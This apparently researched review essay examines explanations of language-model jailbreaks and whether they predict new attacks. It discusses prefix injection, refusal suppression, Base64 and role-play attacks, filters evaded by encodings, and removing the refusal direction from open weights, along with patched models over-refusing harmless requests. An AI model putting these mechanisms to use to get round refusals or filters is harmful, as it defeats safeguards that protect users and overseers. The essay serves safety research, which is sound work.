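# Explanations of jailbreaks in language models, and whether they predict new attacks

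## What is a jailbreak, and what counts as predicting one?

A jailbreak is a changed version of a request that gets a language model to answer what its developers trained it to refuse. ChatGPT users have shared jailbreaks on social media since OpenAI released it in late 2022, and researchers have added many of their own. A survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) covers 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences. Researchers have also tried to explain why the attacks work. Some blame the way developers train models, some look for the cause inside the network, and some derive it mathematically.

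Developers would most like an explanation of jailbreaks to help them anticipate new attacks. Even a correct explanation is of little use to a defender if it only ever comes after the attack. To judge whether an explanation predicts new attacks, we need to know how a model comes to refuse requests, what researchers count as a successful attack, and how specific a claim must be to count as a prediction.

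### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they start with a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, are random. They run it on a large body of text and adjust the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, since both patterns appear on web pages.

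Instruction tuning trains the base model to follow requests. *Instella* (2025), for example, describes a fully open model with three billion parameters that was tuned with three passes over 2.3 million instruction-response pairs, followed by a round of direct preference optimization. That method uses pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred to the other, and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one.

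Safety training, the later stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, mostly reuses this machinery. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the simplest version. For a request x and a target response made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimizes

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token. The training set mixes ordinary requests and their answers with harmful requests and refusals. Nothing in the formula marks a refusal as special; it is simply the text that follows a certain sort of request. A little of it goes a long way. The same paper cites earlier experiments in which refusals made up about 5% of the data, and the resulting model responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

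*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) shows how much the later stages of training change a model's safety. On a multilingual safety test where lower is safer, Llama 3.1 scored 19.8 as a base model and 0.8 after tuning, and the open model Apertus went from 12.2 to 0.7. But tuning also raised Apertus's score for refusing harmless requests from 2.1 to 82.6. The base version of Apertus 1.5 already scored 0.4 on the safety test, so models may learn some of the habit of refusing before safety training begins.

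A refusal is a kind of text that training has made probable. Companies also run separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, but the model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, software draws one, and the cycle repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens are drawn. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to the small open model Llama 2-7B. The model answered none of them when asked once each. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests according to an automated judge, and to about 42% according to an informal reading by hand.

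### Requests, modified requests and access

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a request P, which the model's safety training covers, by submitting a modified request P′. For example, P might ask for help with vandalism. The attacker may use the model's replies to choose the next P′.

Wei and colleagues sorted the replies by hand into refusals, harmful answers on the topic of P, and "unclear" replies, in which the model misunderstood P′ or went off topic, for instance by explaining bath bombs when asked about bombs. The unclear label matters because an attack can fail without the model refusing. When they wrote their requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, 3% of the replies from Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model of spring 2023, were harmful and 91% were unclear. The model usually failed to understand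 the cipher and rarely refused.

The boundaries of the definition are unclear. An attacker may send P repeatedly without changing it, and the formal account in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) covers this case by treating "no change" as one possible transformation. Prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page redirects a model from its task, overlaps with jailbreaking. Mia and colleagues count it as jailbreaking only when it gets around a safety policy.

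Wei and colleagues had black-box access to the models they attacked, meaning they could send text and read replies but could not see the weights. White-box access provides the weights, and with them the internal activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer) and the gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. Researchers need white-box access to test a claim about a model's internals, and the models that allow it tend to be small. Many of the models that people most want to protect are large and closed. Whether results from open models apply to closed ones is a question of transfer, which is an attack's success on requests or models it was not made for.

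### How to count a success

Researchers report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under the attack, as scored by people or by a judge model. Suppose there are n requests, up to K responses to each, and a judge J that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The usual attack success rate is the fraction of the n requests for which J returns 1 on at least one response. The rate therefore counts requests rather than attempts. K and J vary widely between studies.

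A jailbreak's measured success rate depends on K, the number of attempts allowed per request. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and another 0.31 on the same model. They found that the higher-scoring method had drawn 392 responses per request and kept the best, while the other had drawn one. They then sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to Llama 2-7B, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and the success rate was 0.83. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 0.88, with a similar but not identical judge.

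The requests used to test jailbreaks can themselves be flawed, because answering them may not clearly break the model's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten supposedly harmful requests in that earlier study's political activities category and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on the judge. Early studies counted any response as a success if it did not open with a stock refusal phrase (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). This test is easy to run and repeatable, but it counts gibberish as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that existing evaluation methods significantly overstated how effective jailbreaks were compared with human judgment. It proposed a rubric in which a judge model decides whether a response is a refusal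 (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The score is (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8, which runs from 0 to 1.

Nguyen and colleagues applied both approaches to an attack that translates requests into low-resource languages, those with little text available for training models. Across 150 combinations of request and model, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, but only 2.7% of the time according to a judge that followed the StrongREJECT rubric. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. But the rubric was more lenient than a specially trained classifier on an attack built on nested fiction, which scored 37.3% with the rubric and zero with the classifier.

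A judge's errors may not cancel out. If a judge recognizes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures, and the true success rate is α, the rate it reports will average TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both give way exactly half the time, with a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The reported rate is 0.46 for one model (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16) and 0.60 for the other (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30). A similar problem appeared in practice when Neuwinger and colleagues checked their results for Apertus with other judges. With two judges, translating requests out of English raised measured attack success by 4.1 and 3.5 points, and with another it lowered it by 1.6 points.

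Judges are getting better. The best of the six that Mu compared splits each harmful request into sub-questions and scores them separately. It agreed with human labels on 92.3% of one English dataset and 95.2% of another. Still, an attack success rate means little without the number of samples (K) and the judge used, and a later author can meet a forecast of "high success" by drawing more samples.

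### A short vocabulary for the inside of a model

Explanations based on a network's internals share a few terms. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the rest of the layer processes each token's vector separately.

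A vector that long can carry many features at once. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in this space, meaning fixed proportions among the vector's numbers. A common way to find the direction is to average the residual stream over many texts that have the feature, then subtract its average over texts that lack it. If r is the result, scaled to length 1, then the dot product r·x measures how strongly x carries the feature. Refusal seems to have such a direction in many models.

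A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum and a threshold, that researchers train on activations to read off some property, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction to see what depended on it. To ablate a direction r, they replace x with x − (r·x)r, which removes only the component of x along r. In activation patching, they copy internal states from one run into another. For example, a researcher might run a model on a plain request that it refuses, run it again on the jailbroken version, and copy one layer's activations from the jailbroken run into the plain one. If the model now answers, that layer holds enough of what the jailbreak changed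 to undo the refusal.

Researchers use such tools to try to map what *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) calls refusal circuits, the sets of attention heads and other components that implement refusal. Wei and colleagues use the word "ablation" more loosely, for changes to an attack's wording that leave the network unchanged.

### Four grades of prediction

The claim that a theory predicts a jailbreak can be modest or very bold. This section separates four grades of prediction, from the easiest to the hardest. An attack family here means a group of jailbreaks that work on the same principle.

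- Fit after the fact: people already know the attack, and the explanation accounts for it. Wei and colleagues attribute a widely shared role-play jailbreak to competing objectives, a conflict between following instructions and staying safe.
- Prediction within a family: the family is known, and the explanation says which prompts, strings or models it will work on. On the same account, an attack that dictates the opening words of the reply should weaken if those words are a neutral greeting, and on GPT-4 its success rate duly fell from 22% to 6%.
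- Prediction across families: the explanation says how a model will behave under types of attack that the study left out. A probe trained only on role-play jailbreaks would pass this test if it also flagged harmful requests in cipher.
- Prediction of a new family: the explanation names a kind of attack before anyone has shown it. An author would have managed this by deducing from a theory of training that translation into rare languages gets past refusals, and publishing before the first demonstration.

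Philosophers have long disputed whether it matters if a theory comes before or after the evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory cannot predict a surprising result by luck, and John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports Whewell. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, and it fits the same evidence, but almost anyone would rather bet on the second person's final prediction, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. We likewise want to know whether the reasoning that produced an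 explanation of jailbreaks would correctly predict the next one.

Strictly, whether a theory predicted an attack depends on whether the theorist built it to fit that attack, and dates are only a guide to this. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* accordingly makes prediction depend on what the predictor knew, so a researcher who deduces an attack without knowing that a forum user has already posted it has still predicted it. But outsiders cannot check what a researcher knew, and dates are the best public substitute. If an attack was circulating in April and the paper explaining it came out in July, the author could have fitted the explanation to the attack, knowingly or not. Model versions also matter, because a forecast that was true of one version may be false of the next. Wei and colleagues collected their data on each model within six days because companies keep updating the models.

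The philosopher John Worrall adds that when researchers use data to set an adjustable number in a theory, those data lend no support to the theory's core. For example, if researchers fit a formula to jailbreak success rates at ten attempts, support for the formula has to come from correct predictions about other numbers of attempts, such as ten thousand.

Vague predictions also earn credit too easily. Karl Popper wanted predictions to risk being wrong, and in 2023 "some unusual input will work" was almost certain to be right. Wei and colleagues tried 29 ways of altering a set of requests on GPT-4, and 27 of them drew harmful answers more often than the plain requests did, a few by only one request in 32. A forecast therefore has to name the input and the model, and say roughly how strong the attack will be in a given number of attempts. Wei and colleagues named an input and a model, but no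 success rate, when they remarked that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in one particular cipher but that GPT-5 might.

If researchers build an attack from their own explanation and it succeeds, that is evidence for the explanation, since the attack could have failed. But it can also succeed for unrelated reasons. The strongest attack in *Jailbroken* had a 94% success rate on GPT-4, but it combined five techniques drawn from both of the failure modes the paper proposes, so the result doesn't show which techniques mattered. The paper's controlled comparisons give better evidence. An attack that told the model not to use common refusal phrases worked on 25% of requests, and on none when the instructions encouraged those phrases instead. However, a theory that refusal depends mainly on the first few words of the reply would also predict this drop, without assuming any conflict between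 the model's objectives.

Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a hypothesis would probably fail it were the hypothesis false, a notion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also covers. When nearly every odd input jailbreaks a model, correctly predicting that another one will is not a severe test of a theory. Predicting that the model would refuse an equally strange input would be harder to get right by luck.

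## Do competing objectives and mismatched generalization explain jailbreaks?

In July 2023 Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in the training of chat models. One is competing objectives, where a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions and continue text against its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where a prompt takes a form the model can read but its safety training did not cover. Researchers still sort new attacks into these two categories. But the account explains jailbreaks, rather than just sorting them, only if experiments could contradict it.

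### How competing objectives would produce a jailbreak

For most prompts, the same response is consistent with a model's training to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A competing-objectives attack is a prompt that the model can refuse only by doing something the rest of its training strongly discouraged.

In prefix injection, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a particular eager phrase and continue from there. Wei and colleagues think this works in two steps. First, the model writes the phrase because the instruction looks harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. After that, an answer is much more likely than a refusal, because refusals almost never follow an eager promise to help in pretraining text.

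In refusal suppression, the attacker tells the model not to use apologies, disclaimers or the usual vocabulary of refusals. Following these rules makes the model less likely to produce the tokens that usually begin a refusal, so it starts its reply some other way. Once it has begun an answer, its training on text favors finishing over stopping abruptly. Rules about style can have the same effect. For instance, if the attacker allows only short words, the model's professionally worded refusals would break the rule.

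Wei and colleagues place the root of the conflict in the formula that developers optimize. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 builds on. In simplified form, its training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ·E[log π(z)].

Here r(x, y) is the score that a reward model, trained on people's preferences, gives to a reply y to the prompt x. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model π moves away from π₀, the model before this stage. The third rewards π for still predicting ordinary pretraining text z. β and γ weight these two terms. Only the reward r pushes the model towards new refusals, while the other terms keep it close to its earlier behavior.

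A standard result shows what this does to a forced opening. If we drop the pretraining term and assume perfect optimization, the trained model's odds of refusing rather than answering, given whatever it has already written, are

(odds of refusing under π₀) × e^(Δ/β),

where Δ is the extra reward for refusing. Suppose that e^(Δ/β) is 1,000. If π₀ would refuse and answer equally often, the trained model refuses 1,000 times for every answer. But suppose an eager opening cuts the odds of refusing under π₀ to 1 in 100,000. The trained model then answers 100 times for every refusal. Real training falls short of this ideal, and the numbers here are invented, but the formula shows how a fixed preference for refusing can lose to an opening that makes refusal improbable enough. More data and more parameters don't remove the trade-off. Wei and colleagues therefore suggested that developers might have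 to build human values into pretraining itself.

### How mismatched generalization would produce one

Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is far more varied, so a model picks up abilities that no safety example exercises. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models probably learn to read Base64 from web text, and they can follow instructions written in it. Their safety training probably contains no harmful requests in Base64, so they haven't been trained to refuse them. Both claims about training are inferences, since Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they attacked.

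Base64 is one of many ways to disguise a request. An attacker can also encode the characters in Morse code, replace words with synonyms, split a sensitive word into pieces, translate the whole request, or ask the model to devise its own code. Other attacks in this category leave the request in plain language. The attacker places it among unrelated tasks, asks for the answer in an unusual format, or asks for a page in the style of a particular website. On this account, all these attacks succeed because the prompts don't resemble the safety examples from which the model learned to refuse.

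The account also implies that some weaknesses should appear only as models become more capable, because a model that cannot interpret a disguised request cannot answer it.

### What the experiments found

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, counting the plain request as a control, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, the attempts companies make to provoke bad behavior from their models so that they can train against it. These requests should have been hard targets. The researchers then ran the three best attacks on 317 more requests, which GPT-4 had written and which neither GPT-4 nor Claude answered when asked plainly. To avoid fitting the attacks to these requests, they did not look at them until they had collected the data. These are the shares of the 32 requests that drew harmful answers:

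| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Eager opening (prefix injection) | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Neutral opening | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Ban on refusal phrases (refusal suppression) | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Rules that encourage refusal phrases | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% | 97% |
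| The strongest combination on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% | 3% |

Attacks that combined techniques were the most successful. The combination that worked best on GPT-4 did almost as well on the 317 unseen requests as on the original 32, succeeding on 93% of the unseen requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. For each of the original 32, at least one attack worked on each model.

The pairs of rows that differ only in the opening or the rules test competing objectives directly, though with 32 requests the numbers are small. The eager opening worked on seven requests on GPT-4, and the neutral one worked on two. If the two were equally effective, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in seven. The difference is clearer on GPT-3.5, where the eager opening worked on nine requests and the neutral one on one. Neither opening worked on Claude, so the comparison there can't show whether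 one is more effective. The evidence on refusal phrases is stronger, because banning them worked on eight, five and nine requests on the three models, while encouraging them worked on none.

The best evidence for mismatched generalization comes from requests encoded in Base64. GPT-4 could decode them and answered a third, while 91% of GPT-3.5's replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't decode the requests. Role-play prompts, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale removes some weaknesses and adds others. But GPT-4 also had more extensive safety training, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

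### What was already public, and what was a forecast

Most of the principles behind these attacks were public before July 2023. A Reddit user had posted the best-known role-play prompt in 2022. By early 2023, both users and researchers had described attacks that split up sensitive words. In March 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted that talking to GPT-4 in Morse code jailbroke it. Wei and colleagues cite all of these, and they took four of their 30 methods from a website where users shared and rated jailbreaks. Their account explains role-play and word splitting only after the fact. Base64 is somewhat closer to a prediction, but it applies the same principle as Morse code, so it is at most a prediction of a new variant of a known attack.

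They were bolder about future models, arguing that as models become more capable, the set of inputs to defend grows and each new ability can open a new way around refusals. They thought GPT-5 might follow ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16% of requests in ROT13 and unclear replies to 62%. The forecast covers only what a later model could read, not whether it would refuse, which is what a defender needs to know.

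Later results on smaller models support the claim that an attack works only if the model has the ability it relies on. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that none of the open models it tested could decode ROT13, and that Llama 3.1-8B couldn't decode Base64 either. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could decode Base64, and about a fifth of their replies to 150 encoded requests passed a low threshold for harmfulness. This is weak support, since hardly any theory would predict that a model answers a question it can't read. The riskier claim is that when models gain an ability, they won't at first refuse harmful requests that use it.

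Wei and colleagues concluded from this that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. A filter that runs on a weaker model is the clearest violation. If the main model can read Base64 but the filter can't, harmful requests and answers can pass through the filter undetected. The researchers expected the problem to grow, since stronger models might hide content in their output in ways that people would also miss.

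This forecast has held up well. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 attack that got past commercial prompt filters by using encodings the filters could not decode. Wei and colleagues had described this failure and its cause three years earlier. Their forecast was limited to encoded inputs, but it was right about a new target.

They also left open whether white-box access would allow stronger jailbreaks and how well attacks spread over several turns of conversation would work. Both kinds of attack later became important, but they had not predicted that either would work, and they already cited a multi-step attack that had extracted personal information from ChatGPT. They had some evidence on another question, whether people could automate the discovery of jailbreaks. When they asked models to disguise requests for themselves, Claude sometimes reinvented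 Base64, and GPT-4 produced Spanish with symbols in place of letters.

### How quickly single attacks stopped working

By the time Wei and colleagues presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in late 2023, some of their attacks had almost stopped working on GPT-4. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) retested four of the attacks that October in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, using 520 different requests and a later version of the model. Base64 now succeeded on 0.19% of requests, less than the 0.96% for plain English. Prefix injection succeeded on 2.5% and refusal suppression on 11.9%. The popular role-play prompt still worked on 55.8%.

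Some of the drop may come from using different requests, but Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added protections. The model version they tested dates from June 2023, a month before Wei and colleagues published their paper. Wei and colleagues had shared preliminary findings with OpenAI before submitting it, so the company could have acted on those findings.

If gaps in safety training cause jailbreaks, filling a gap should stop the attacks that use it. The near disappearance of the Base64 attack is consistent with this. The decline of prefix injection is harder to explain by competing objectives. Wei and colleagues attributed the attack to the training objective rather than the data, yet its success rate fell from 22% to 2.5%, and no one has reported that OpenAI changed its objective. They had partly anticipated this, writing that the same principles carry over between models even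 when specific prompts need changes. The role-play prompt, which also dictates how the unsafe part of the reply begins, supports their claim. But their explanation can't be used to predict which wordings will survive a patch.

A targeted patch can also make a model fail on harmless questions, as happened with Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Three of the four prompts from the sharing site failed on every request, and the fourth worked on 9% of them. But under two of these prompts, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn".

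A patched model may therefore be refusing the format rather than the request. Wei and colleagues used only that one harmless question as a control. Zhang and colleagues ran a fuller version of the check on four open models with seven to eight billion parameters. They replaced letters with lookalike characters in 100 harmful requests and in 100 harmless requests on matching themes. Then they computed the harm gap:

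harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless ones.

In plain text, Llama 3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. With the lookalike characters, it refused 99% of both. The model would have looked very safe on an ordinary jailbreak test, which sends only harmful requests. With the same characters, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of harmful requests but only 30% of harmless ones. With characters from a mathematical bold alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

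These results are hard to reconcile with mismatched generalization as Wei and colleagues stated it. They expected a model outside the range of its safety training to respond "without safety considerations", but Llama 3.1-8B refused nearly everything. A more cautious version of the account, in which refusal no longer depends on harmfulness when inputs are unfamiliar, fits both outcomes. However, it doesn't predict whether an unfamiliar input will jailbreak the model or make it refuse nearly everything.

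The unfamiliar characters may not be the main cause. Prompts in such tests usually include a template that describes the text as encoded and asks the model to work with it. When Zhang and colleagues put readable requests inside the same template, they found that the template accounted for the loss of the harm gap on two of the four models. They also followed one model family through three stages of further training, over which the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 on encoded text. Training on ordinary requests therefore carried over to encoded ones, but the gap on encoded text was still much smaller at the end.

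### Looking for the conflict inside the network

If two objectives compete, researchers with white-box access should be able to find some parts of the network that promote answering and others that promote refusing. They should also be able to change whether the model answers by strengthening either.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for such parts in Llama 2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared two prompts that contained the same harmful request and the same eager opening. The first prompt placed the opening inside the user's message, while the second placed it after the end of that message, as if the model had already begun its reply. Llama 2 never gave a harmful answer to the first version, but it gave harmful answers to the second on 16%, about 25% and 58% of requests in three test sets. Since the words were the same, the difference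 came from their position. This isolates the second step in the explanation of prefix injection, because the model no longer has to agree to write the opening.

To find the attention heads responsible, they used activation patching on one head at a time and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They then switched off the most influential heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if this raised the attack success rate and a continuation head if it lowered it. On the test set with the 58% success rate, switching off three safety heads raised the rate to 75%, and switching off three continuation heads lowered it to 44%. Switching off three random heads left the rate at 58%. Multiplying the output of the three continuation heads by five raised the rate to 92%, while doing the same to the three safety heads cut it to 16%.

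This is good evidence that separate components push in opposite directions, but weaker evidence that one side's function is to continue text. Deng and colleagues named the continuation heads for their effect on jailbreaks, and a head that makes harmful answers more likely might do so by making the model obey the user rather than by continuing text in general. The attack also kept most of its effect without these heads. In Llama 2, the safety heads mainly helped the model recognize that a request was harmful, while in Qwen2.5 they mainly helped it carry out the refusal.

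In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied an effect close to refusal suppression in a test format that nobody designed as an attack. Safety researchers often test for dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and models answer these with a letter even when they refuse the same question in open form. Epifantsev and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1-8B usually refused in open form and changed the instructions piece by piece. When they told the model that it faced a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token that typically starts its refusals remained between 0.34 and 0.52. That probability fell from about 0.5 to about 0.05 when they demanded a single letter as the whole answer.

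The answer letter became probable quite suddenly, between layers 15 and 18, whereas in the open form of the question the refusal token gained probability slowly from about layer 11. Switching off the ten heads that contributed most to the letters raised the refusal token's probability from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads from the same layers had no such effect. So the demand for a letter does seem to compete with refusal, but removing those heads restored only about a tenth of the refusal seen without the demand. Part of the rise might also be arithmetic, since token probabilities sum to one and the correct letter's probability fell by more than 0.1. Switching off heads in Qwen3-8B did not bring refusal back.

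In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a single jailbreak through the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a mixture of causes. The attack hid the name of a weapon in the initials of a harmless phrase. The model spelled out the word letter by letter, without first forming an internal representation of the whole word. Even after it had written the word, the features linked to harmful requests were only weakly active. It started to give instructions, then broke off and refused at the start of the next sentence. The researchers could make the model refuse immediately by artificially activating a feature for making the weapon at the point where the word appeared.

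The start of this jailbreak looks like mismatched generalization. The disguise kept the model from connecting the weapon with the request to make one, so it didn't refuse. The rest looks more like competing objectives, because the pressure to stay grammatical and consistent kept the model answering until the end of its sentence. The researchers reasoned that if the model gets its chance to refuse at the end of a sentence, an instruction that stops it from ending sentences should delay the refusal. Adding such an instruction made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. Knowledge of the mechanism therefore suggested a change to the attack before anyone had tested that change, though only for one prompt on one model.

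### Can two categories absorb any attack?

The two categories may be so broad that any jailbreak would fit both. Every successful jailbreak uses an ability the model has, on an input where its safety training failed to produce a refusal, which is very nearly the definition of mismatched generalization. Whatever makes the model answer has also outweighed whatever makes it refuse, and we could always call this a competition between objectives. We can't use categories that fit every success to predict which attack will succeed next.

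Some jailbreaks can be placed in either category. Wei and colleagues list requests for unusual output formats, such as the data format JSON, as examples of mismatched generalization, but they class an attack that demands JSON output as style injection, a form of competing objectives. The single-letter answers that Epifantsev and colleagues studied could also fit either category. The demand for a letter rules out a refusal, which points to competing objectives, but safety training may also have included few multiple-choice questions, which would point to mismatched generalization.

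Even Base64, Wei and colleagues' leading example of mismatched generalization, seems to get much of its strength from a mechanism they introduced under competing objectives. On GPT-4 the attack worked on 11 of 32 requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, but on only three when just the request was encoded and two when just the reply was. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more, but the difference on GPT-4 was a single request, and on Claude encoding just the reply worked more often. They suggested that an encoded reply helps because the first words of a reply guide whether the model refuses, a property that prefix injection also uses.

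Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) draw the boundaries differently in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They classify forced openings as mismatched generalization, reasoning that safety training covers harmful requests but not replies that have already begun to comply. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for attacks that use small wording changes or meaningless strings. Their definition of it, a shortage of safety examples in some region of harmful inputs, is hard to distinguish from mismatched generalization. Ten of the text attacks they classify exploit at least two of the three weaknesses.

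*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that combining prompt elements raised attack success on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% to 71.4%, or from one to five of the seven categories of harm tested. Two of the elements together did as well as all three. Shida and colleagues treat this as support for mismatched generalization, because safety training had covered the elements separately but not in combination. But they also say that the combination works by overloading the model, leaving it too little capacity to check for harm. The experiment does not separate these two causes, although more training examples would fix a gap in coverage but might do little about an overload. The researchers did not measure load, and they did not test whether equally demanding work of a kind that safety training already covers would also raise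 attack success.

Defenders of the account can reply that it does more than label attacks, and they are right about its explanations of particular attacks. Prefix injection and refusal suppression have proposed mechanisms, with steps that researchers can test separately, and most of the tests so far have supported them. The comparisons of openings and of rules about refusal phrases could both have produced results that contradicted the account. The experiments on attention heads would also have failed if strengthening the continuation heads had made no difference.

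The reply is a weaker defense of the two categories as a general theory of jailbreaks. If the neutral opening had worked as well as the eager one, Wei and colleagues would have had to give up their explanation of prefix injection, but they could have kept competing objectives and illustrated it with other attacks. Something similar happened with Claude v1.3, where prefix injection failed on all 32 requests. Wei and colleagues kept competing objectives in their account, and combination attacks that included prefix injection worked on most of the same requests.

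## What happens inside a model when a jailbreak stops it refusing?

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization describe weaknesses in training, and many attacks fit either category. Researchers can also study a model's activations. If these show whether the model represented a request as harmful and whether it was about to refuse, researchers can tell whether an attack disrupted the recognition of harm or the refusal. Most of this work builds on a June 2024 finding that refusal in many open models depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream.

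### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the residual stream just after each request, at the template tokens that close the user's message and open the reply. For each layer and each of these tokens they computed a difference in means,

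d = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests),

where h is the residual stream vector at that layer and token. This gave them many candidates. They kept the one that worked best on another 64 requests, meaning that removing it stopped refusals, adding it caused them, and the model otherwise behaved much as before. The refusal direction r is this d scaled to length 1.

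To remove the direction, they ablated it in the usual way:

h′ = h − (r·h)r.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). The dot product r·h is 3, so we subtract 3r = (1.8, 2.4) from h to get h′ = (3.2, −2.4). Since r·h′ = 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, h′ has no component along r. Arditi and colleagues removed this component at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could add it back.

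To add the direction, they added the full difference d at one layer only, so h′ = h + d. This moves h for a harmless request by the average gap between harmless and harmful requests. If d is (3, 4) in the example, h becomes (8, 4), and its component along r rises from 3 to 8.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far less and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Only the activations changed, not the prompts, so this is causal evidence that the direction affects refusal. The models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed when the direction was removed, so removing it did not simply damage them.

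But refusal may involve more than this direction. With the direction removed, Llama 2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when run without its default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines. With the system prompt, it gave harmful answers to 22.6%. For Llama 2-70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Further checks suggested that the prompt's content does not fully explain the gap, so Llama 2 seems to have some other way of withholding harmful answers.

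The account implied that anyone with a model's weights could edit them to remove most refusals, and Arditi and colleagues showed that this works. This counts as a prediction within a family, because researchers already knew that further training on harmful examples removes refusals from open models, and an earlier attack had got past refusals by adding vectors to the activations. The new edit needed no examples of harmful answers. But it is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction while the model runs, so its success was no longer in doubt. An attacker who can only send text also can't use it.

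The largest of the 13 models is small compared with many deployed ones. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to larger or proprietary models.

### What one adversarial suffix did to it

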